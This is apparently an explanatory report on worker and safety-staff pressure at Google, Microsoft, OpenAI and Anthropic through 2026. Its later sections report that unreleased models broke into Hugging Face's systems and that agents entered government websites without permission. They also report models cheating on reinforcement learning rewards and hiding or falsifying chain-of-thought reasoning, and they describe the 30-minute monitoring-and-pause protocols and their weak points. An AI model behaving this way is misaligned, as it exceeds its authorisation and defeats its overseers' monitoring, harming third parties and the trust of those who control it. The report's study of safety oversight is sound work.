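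On this evidence the policy is a reassuring measure, because Google can rarely see a breach and could do little about one. This isn't certain, because the final terms of use are secret and may differ from what Google's staff expected in 2021. Google has not tried to clear this up. It answered The Intercept's detailed questions with a statement from the year before, which ended "Nothing has changed." In 2025 Alphabet's board also advised shareholders to vote against an independent audit of how customers use its products in conflict zones. The board cited Google's existing oversight and its AI Principles, from which Google had removed the bans on weapons and surveillance a few months earlier. EFF accuses both Google and Amazon of choosing to look the other way.

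### The sit-ins of April 2024

No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by Google and Amazon workers and outside groups, has opposed Nimbus since 2021. On 16 April 2024 its supporters occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, including the Sunnyvale office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. They stayed for hours, until police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 employees the next day, and by the campaign's count the total reached about 50 within a week.

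Google's head of security, Chris Rackow, told staff that the protesters had taken over office space, defaced property and physically obstructed colleagues. Google later said it had confirmed that everyone it fired was directly involved in the disruption. The campaign called the firings retaliation and said some of the 50 had not taken part at all. Some of the fired workers complained to the federal labour board.

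Google's reason for the firings would hold at almost any employer, since few companies let staff occupy an executive's office, whatever the cause. It is harder to tell whether Google also fired bystanders, because it has not published its evidence. If it did, as the campaign says, employees learned that they could be fired for standing near a protest.

The dismissals did Google little harm. The fifty people dismissed were about one in 3,600 of Alphabet's staff, and nobody has suggested that the company could not replace them. If Google had given the protesters what they wanted, it would have lost the income from Nimbus and might also have had to pay Israel for breaking the contract. In the 2018 dispute over Maven, it had only needed to let the contract run out.

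### Microsoft's first review

Microsoft had no such special agreement with Israel. Its standard terms applied to the Ministry of Defense, so Microsoft could cut off a user who broke them.

In early 2025 reporters obtained internal Microsoft data on the Israeli military's use of Azure, the company's cloud platform. The military's use had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). The military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then cross-checked the results with its own AI systems for choosing air-strike targets. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, had been campaigning against the contracts since 2024.

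Microsoft responded with an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In mid-May, Microsoft (2025) reported "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or the company's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It also acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025).

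Microsoft was fairly open in the statement that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other suppliers' clouds, such as Nimbus. But the recordings that soon embarrassed Microsoft were in its own data centres, which neither limit covered.

### The recordings in the Netherlands

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and a Hebrew-language partner published an investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. +972's article, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

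Unit 8200 had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. With Azure it could store the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, and sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear from the documents how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources told the reporters the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

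How much Microsoft knew is disputed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then helped build a separate area for the unit within Azure. Microsoft said that Nadella attended for only ten minutes, that the work concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. An intelligence source thought managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, because the unit had told them it was out of space and the files were audio. The Israeli military at first said its agreements with companies were legally supervised. After publication, it denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data at all, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found soon afterwards.

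### The second review and the partial shutdown

Nine days after the article, Microsoft announced a second review, run by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from an outside consulting firm. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, with their storage and AI services, for one unit of the ministry.

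Most of the business continued. Microsoft still sells software, professional services, cloud computing and AI services, including translation, to the ministry, and helps Israel with cybersecurity. The Israeli military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them. An Israeli security official, who had an obvious reason to play down the decision, told the agency that it would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of No Azure for Apartheid, had the opposite interest but also thought that Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services".

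Microsoft's decision probably did little to stop the surveillance. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), The Guardian later reported that the recordings seemed to have left the Netherlands after its first article and that Unit 8200 planned to move them to Amazon. Some or all of them may have been gone before Microsoft acted. Still, Microsoft stopped providing services for a use that its own terms prohibited. Lawfare likened the shutdown to a "kill switch" and saw it as a new practical power of private companies to limit state surveillance.

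### Why the two reviews came out differently

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Result announced | May 2025 | September 2025; final summary in June 2026 |
| Who ran it | Microsoft, with an unnamed outside firm | Covington & Burling, with an unnamed technical consultancy |
| Main question | Did anyone use Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza? | Did an Israeli unit store mass-surveillance recordings on Azure? |
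| Material | Interviews with dozens of employees, documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails, messages |
| What Microsoft published | A statement | An email to staff, then a short summary |

Access explains little of the difference between the two reviews. Both relied on Microsoft's own records, and Microsoft says nobody opened the ministry's files during its investigation. The records of storage in the Netherlands already existed in May, but by August the reviewers knew which unit, which country and what kind of file to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian for this, saying it had sources outside Microsoft with "information we could not access".

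The reviews also addressed different questions. Reviewers can use invoices to check how much storage a customer uses, but not whether anyone died because of what was stored. The narrower question only partly excuses the first review, because that review had also cleared the ministry of breaking Microsoft's terms, which already prohibited mass surveillance.

The interviews may have been another weakness of the first review. Globes reported that Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli managers had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. If the people who knew most withheld information, the reviewers could have interviewed dozens of employees and still reached the wrong conclusion.

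The value of a finding of "no evidence" therefore depends on how likely the review was to detect a breach. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a customer is or is not breaking the rules, and that a review would detect a breach with probability *d* and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the outsider should put the probability of a breach at (1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*). The estimate falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent if the review detects nine breaches in ten, but only to 44 per cent if it detects one in five. Microsoft's first review now looks closer to the one-in-five case.

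The second review was better mainly because Microsoft had a precise allegation to test. Even so, the company could confirm only that the storage existed, not what the recordings were used for or whether they had helped to plan air strikes. The review also concentrated on one unit, although +972 Magazine and its partners had found that dozens of Israeli army units bought Azure services. Microsoft has good reason not to open customers' files, because banks and hospitals would not trust a supplier that did. But under this policy, it may not discover the next such use until someone outside the company does.

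### The dismissals at Microsoft

Microsoft kept firing protesters while it investigated their complaints. Nasr, then an engineer on Azure, helped organise a vigil for Palestinians on Microsoft's campus in October 2024. He told In These Times that the company fired him by phone the next day (*AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*). Microsoft declined to discuss the details at the time, citing confidentiality.

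In April 2025 two employees interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations, and the company fired both. One, Vaniya Agrawal (named in Neowin's *There is no evidence that our tech has harmed civilians in Gaza*), had already given notice. The company told the other, Ibtihal Aboussad, that she could have raised her concerns confidentially with her manager but had chosen to cause as much disruption as possible. A month later an engineer who shouted at Nadella during his speech at the annual developer conference also lost his job.

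The protests grew more confrontational that August. Activists, including some employees, camped on the campus in Redmond, near Seattle, and a week later seven people occupied Smith's office. Smith said they had blocked others from entering and hidden phones there as crude listening devices. Microsoft fired two employees over the occupation and two more over the encampment, citing serious policy breaches and safety concerns.

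The protesters reply that they escalated because quieter methods had failed. They have a point about the internal channels, since Microsoft had asked its own employees what was going on and reported "no evidence". Microsoft's case is much stronger against the office occupation than against the vigil, where nobody seems to have stopped anyone from working. By late September, the Associated Press had counted more than a dozen employees fired by Microsoft or arrested by police.

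### What moved Microsoft

Nasr called the partial shutdown "validation that direct action works, that escalation works" in an interview for KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). But Microsoft announced the second review on 15 August 2025, before both the encampment and the sit-in, so those protests cannot have started it. They may have made it harder for Microsoft to end the review with another denial.

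Press coverage best explains the timing. More than a year of protest had produced a review that found nothing, whereas the Guardian's article led to a new review within nine days and a shutdown within seven weeks. Staff deserve some of the credit for the article because the reporters relied on Microsoft sources and leaked documents. The employees who talked to journalists probably achieved more than those who occupied Smith's office, with less risk of dismissal if they stayed anonymous.

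Investors seem to have mattered less at this stage. In July 2025, 60 of them asked Microsoft to review how it deals with customers who misuse its AI. Their shares were worth $80 million, or about 0.002 per cent of the company. A proposal for a report on the subject won over 26 per cent of the vote at the annual meeting in December, but that was more than two months after the shutdown.

The influence of European law is the hardest to judge. In 2022, lawyers at Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German rules on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting service to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Globes reports that Microsoft worried about its legal exposure in Europe. Microsoft has cited only its terms of service, but a company that feared a lawsuit would be unlikely to say so.

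Like Microsoft, Google faced protests, leaks, critical press and a shareholder proposal, yet it kept Nimbus as it was. Microsoft had kept the right to cut off a customer who broke its terms, and the recordings were in the European Union, whereas the Nimbus suppliers had agreed to build in Israel under Israeli law. The contracts may not fully explain the different outcomes, because nobody had published evidence about Nimbus as specific as the Guardian's about Azure. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI, likewise found that success depended on several conditions at once, including harm that people can trace to a particular system and rules that somebody can enforce.

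Most likely, the press evidence forced Microsoft to act, and the ordinary contract let it do so at little cost. Microsoft had expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, which is less than 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue. It disabled some services to one unit, giving up part of that sum but keeping the rest of its Israeli business.

### From the shutdown to late 2026

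In October 2025 Human Rights Watch and other groups published a letter asking Microsoft to go further (Human Rights Watch, *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses*, 2025). Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after investigators from headquarters had questioned him about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several managers responsible for governance also left, and Microsoft temporarily put the Israeli office under its French subsidiary. Microsoft declined to comment on Globes' account, and EFF complained that the public had to guess at the link between the investigation and the departure. EFF also noted that Microsoft had never explained exactly which services it had suspended.

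Microsoft closed the matter in June with a brief account, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's findings had not changed since September, and the summary does not mention Haimovich. The company promised five improvements:

- stricter human rights checks before it signs national-security contracts
- a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
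- periodic reviews of its policies as circumstances change
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use
- an anonymous channel for reporting misuse of its technology

The checks before signing could reduce risk if the people who do them can block a sale, but Microsoft has not said whether they can. The work on clearances addresses a problem Google also has, which is that a cleared employee may know about a harmful use but be unable to tell headquarters. The reporting channel would have been useful to anyone at Microsoft who suspected what the audio files were, but its value depends on what Microsoft does with the reports, which outsiders cannot see. None of the five measures commits Microsoft to checking what a customer stores.

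The improvements did not satisfy the protesters. Activists demonstrated at that month's developer conference in San Francisco, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*. In July a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to use their power as the people who build its technology, the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) also announced that shareholders with more than $300 million in Microsoft stock had refiled the human rights proposal for a vote on 8 December 2026.

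Microsoft's contract with Israel's Ministry of Defense is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes reports that both sides want to continue on a smaller scale. The ministry's computing units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, whose contracts make it much harder for those companies to cut off a customer as Microsoft did.

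## Safety staff who left OpenAI and other labs, and what they had been promised

Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies think their employers are building systems that nobody can reliably control. This objection is more basic than that of the protesters at Google and Microsoft, who objected to particular customers, and companies cannot resolve it with a contract clause. They have instead tried to address it with money and computing power for safety research, and more recently with pauses in training and visits from outside inspectors.

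### The promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, led it with Jan Leike, another researcher. OpenAI admitted that it had no way of controlling such a system, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Safety researchers need compute, or computing power, for their experiments, and the company also needs it for its products.

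Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share. Quartz, summarising the reports, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

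OpenAI responded in a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, saying that its compute commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company and that it was keeping the commitment. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, in which OpenAI introduced the team and promised the compute in the same sentence.

The promise was also vague. One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20 per cent each year for four years or 5 per cent a year. The difference matters because the company was growing so fast. Suppose OpenAI used as much compute in the first year as it had secured by July 2023, and its use then doubled every year. Over four years it would use 15 times the 2023 amount (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). A fifth of the 2023 amount, spread over the whole period, would be only 1.3 per cent of that total, and even a fifth of it every year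 would be 5.3 per cent. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving safety a small and shrinking share of its resources. But in the first year, even the smaller commitment would have given the team 5 per cent, well above the New Yorker's figure.

The team might have reduced a risk if it had received the promised compute. Because it didn't, the promise mainly reassured people. The reassurance didn't last, since the researchers knew when they didn't get the chips they asked for.

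### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever had voted with the board to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and had largely disappeared from view after Altman returned a few days later. On leaving, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI, but Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike also asked those who stayed to change the company from inside, telling them, "I am counting on you" (quoted in Goldman, 2024). Within days OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its work into other research groups.

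Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had left by late August, including John Schulman, another founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that OpenAI had lost nearly half of its staff working on the long-term risks of AI. Some left for other reasons. Schulman said OpenAI had supported his safety research and that he wanted to concentrate on it at Anthropic, where Leike had also gone.

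Under the cost model, these were the scarce specialists a company should fear losing. OpenAI lost them anyway, and no one has reported that it delayed a release or changed how it trained a model as a result. Their departures moved safety expertise to Anthropic, a competitor, which may have improved safety there but left fewer people at OpenAI to object to the next decision.

### The exit agreements

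Few former employees had criticised OpenAI in public before May 2024, when the news site Vox reported a reason. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to disparage the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many employees, this equity was worth far more than their savings. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

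Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading the clause, but the threat worked either way, because employees couldn't know that OpenAI would not carry it out.

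The agreements barred former staff from criticizing OpenAI, which was the only way they could still object after leaving. They could also have misled outsiders into taking the silence of former staff as a sign that little was wrong. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and told former employees that it would not enforce the old agreements, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

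### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that the companies knew much about the risks of their systems that they had little obligation to share, and that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it concentrates on illegal conduct. They asked the companies for four commitments:

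- to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let current and former staff raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

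OpenAI said it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's new safety committee. It had already conceded most of the first demand. The fourth demand was much harder for any company to accept, because it would let an employee decide when the other channels had failed.

The signatories wanted to be able to voice their concerns, whereas the Google employees who wrote the Maven letter wanted Google to stop a project. Voicing concerns would help only if somebody with power over the companies listened.

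### Who left in 2026, and why

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, announced he was leaving, in part to write poetry (Axios, 2026). He wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that staff faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not name any decision he thought was wrong. The same week, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, which was supposed to ensure that very capable AI benefits everyone (Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026)). OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation.

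Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew much more attention. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound calm in the press admit in private that they are afraid. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards AI that improves itself.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He gave up those shares, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Giving them up makes him more believable about his own fears, but four months is a short time to judge a company. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

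His former colleagues largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly replied that "Jacob is correct here" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Sam Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that the most senior employees were the most worried, according to Fortune (2026). He also said they keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would build it first.

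Marks's explanation suggests why fewer staff resign over catastrophic risk than express fears about it. An engineer who thinks a drone contract is wrong can leave with a clear conscience, but a researcher who expects somebody to build dangerous AI regardless may think that leaving makes things worse, because a less careful person will do the job. That belief may be right, but it is convenient for the employer, which keeps its worried staff without having to change anything.

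### The Axios report of November 2026

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

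The sources gave two technical reasons. First, both companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is also better at cheating to get the reward, including by getting round safety restrictions. Second, researchers had relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to catch such behaviour, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version.

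None of the sources is named, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen people or half the staff. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, but outsiders cannot check this. The companies did not dispute the central claim, however. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

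Anthropic also answered those who want companies to keep their strongest models internal: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The events of the summer support this. Unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. Anthropic's own staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased system called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental versions it doesn't intend to sell. A safeguard that applies only at release would therefore miss much of what the employees fear.

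### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's first pause: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to count as "Critical", the highest level of danger in the company's own rules, the *Preparedness Framework*. Since April 2025, the framework had required strong safeguards during development for any model at this level, even if the company never released it.

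OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested smaller ones. It also blocked certain research jobs from running code until it had isolated them better from the internet. The company said this was ["not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products"], and it continued smaller-scale training and testing throughout. By 1 September it was preparing to release Astra widely, with the strongest hacking abilities limited to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

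The rule OpenAI introduced with the pause mattered more than the pause itself. Automated monitors now watch training and testing in which a capable model can use tools, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. An alert about a serious security breach goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

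This measure reduces risk and is fairly well designed, because the work stops when there is doubt. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so this safeguard has a computing budget that the Superalignment team never had. Its main weakness is that a model could do a good deal of damage in an hour. The monitors also rely partly on the chain of thought, which research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found to be an unreliable guide to a model's motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew this and had designed its training to make a deceptive chain of thought less likely.

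Anthropic did not follow, saying in a 186-page risk report that it did not need a pause on its most capable models as long as its safeguards were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### The September pause and a delayed release

OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). This time the company stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had also disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission.

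On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised.

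The delay is the clearest case in 2026 of staff concerns holding back a product. Like the engineer who found the fault in the crane simulation, the researchers didn't need a petition, because finding faults was part of their work and their concern was about a particular model. The company also had a commercial reason to listen, since customers don't want an agent that breaks into websites.

### Safety cases and release reviews

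On the day of the delay, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have long relied on safety cases. OpenAI said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard.

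The measures OpenAI announced on 18 November were more concrete. They cover research, staff use and public release as separate stages, and a model needs a review before it moves from one to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. In other cases the system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time staff take to notice a problem and decide to give the order.

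The review before release could stop a dangerous model, but OpenAI's management controls most of it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders approve or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous therefore has to persuade either the leaders who want to sell it or a committee that meets in private. OpenAI decides how much of the safety documentation to publish, so outsiders might not learn that anyone had objected.

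### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI followed on 12 September, when Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" there too. Ten days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported the principles OpenAI wanted evaluators to follow, which included giving the company time to fix problems before they published.

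OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that examines the computations inside them.

The terms vary considerably, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR differs from all of OpenAI's:

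| Assessor | Subject and access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information; Apollo can use what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
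| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating; six weeks from early December | OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |

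The published terms let the assessors inspect and report, but not stop a training run or a release. The nearest substitute is in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which says that the Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report and that Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and a workspace, and it will publish a list of the access it requested but did not get.

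The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap, because those are the models that worried the employees who spoke to Mills. If Transluce finds that one of them deceives its testers, the committee will know, but Transluce cannot tell the public.

Critics complained most about the limits on assessors' contact with staff. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.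 It said that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

A company has good reasons to control access to its secrets, including the risk of theft. But the Right to Warn signatories had asked for an anonymous route to an independent organisation, and the route is not anonymous if an employee must first be identified to the employer. Von Arx's example of the messages is apt, since Microsoft's first review went wrong partly because the reviewers did not know what to look for.

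Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees, saying its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's work looks much like ordinary contracting, though it may still make OpenAI's models safer.

In September, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions. By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation (Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026)). Researchers at Nightingale feared that Apollo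 would be unable to reach a definite finding (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). If Meinke is right, outsiders would learn little about the rest of OpenAI's training from a clean Apollo report. Still, the public heard about the dispute within three weeks of the announcement, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) shows that Apollo had negotiated the right to discuss the limits on its work.

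### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*, which compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

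Even so, METR has the strongest position of any of these assessors, because Anthropic cannot veto its reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. METR has also shown it will publish awkward findings. In November it reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models, which, according to NPR, made people in the field more worried that AI would soon build its successors without human help. Anthropic's management still decides whether to train or release a model, but it now has to consider what METR might say about it.

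### Whether staff pressure brought these measures about

Staff pressure explains only part of the change. OpenAI attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face attack and to Astra's hacking ability, and did not mention employees. The timing supports OpenAI's explanation, though a company might prefer not to credit its critics. A source told Axios that the attack had started a broader shift in thinking at the AI companies, and described "a lot of real concern" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

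The causes are harder to separate in September. Coxon resigned on the 8th, news broke on the 11th that Altman had discussed a joint pause with staff, and Altman promised access for evaluators on the 12th. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links the talk of a pause to resignations and warnings from former researchers as well as to the security incidents. But Altman was also matching a promise by Anthropic, and both companies were preparing to go public. The government also had some influence. AI executives met President Trump at the White House on 29 September, and OpenAI later presented its assessors as fulfilling an agreement made there.

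In 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its main safety team, one of whom was also its chief scientist, and conceded only that former staff could criticise it. In 2026 a researcher resigned after four months at Anthropic, and within days Anthropic and OpenAI were promising to admit outside inspectors. By then their models had broken into other companies' computers, so the public had a reason to believe him. The events of 2024 suggest that resignations alone would not have been enough to secure those promises.

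## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. The refusal came from Anthropic's management, whereas at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI staff had objected and management had decided how much to concede. Hundreds of employees of Anthropic's rivals supported Anthropic.

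### What Anthropic already allowed

Much of the public evidence about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. Anthropic was a willing military supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

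Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its rules for ordinary customers. They permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions became known as Anthropic's red lines.

Anthropic's red lines were only contract terms. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. Still, the Pentagon fought hard to remove them, which suggests it expected them to constrain it, if only by causing arguments with Anthropic.

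### The January memo and the talks

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with "all lawful use" terms, which let the government use a model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two red lines.

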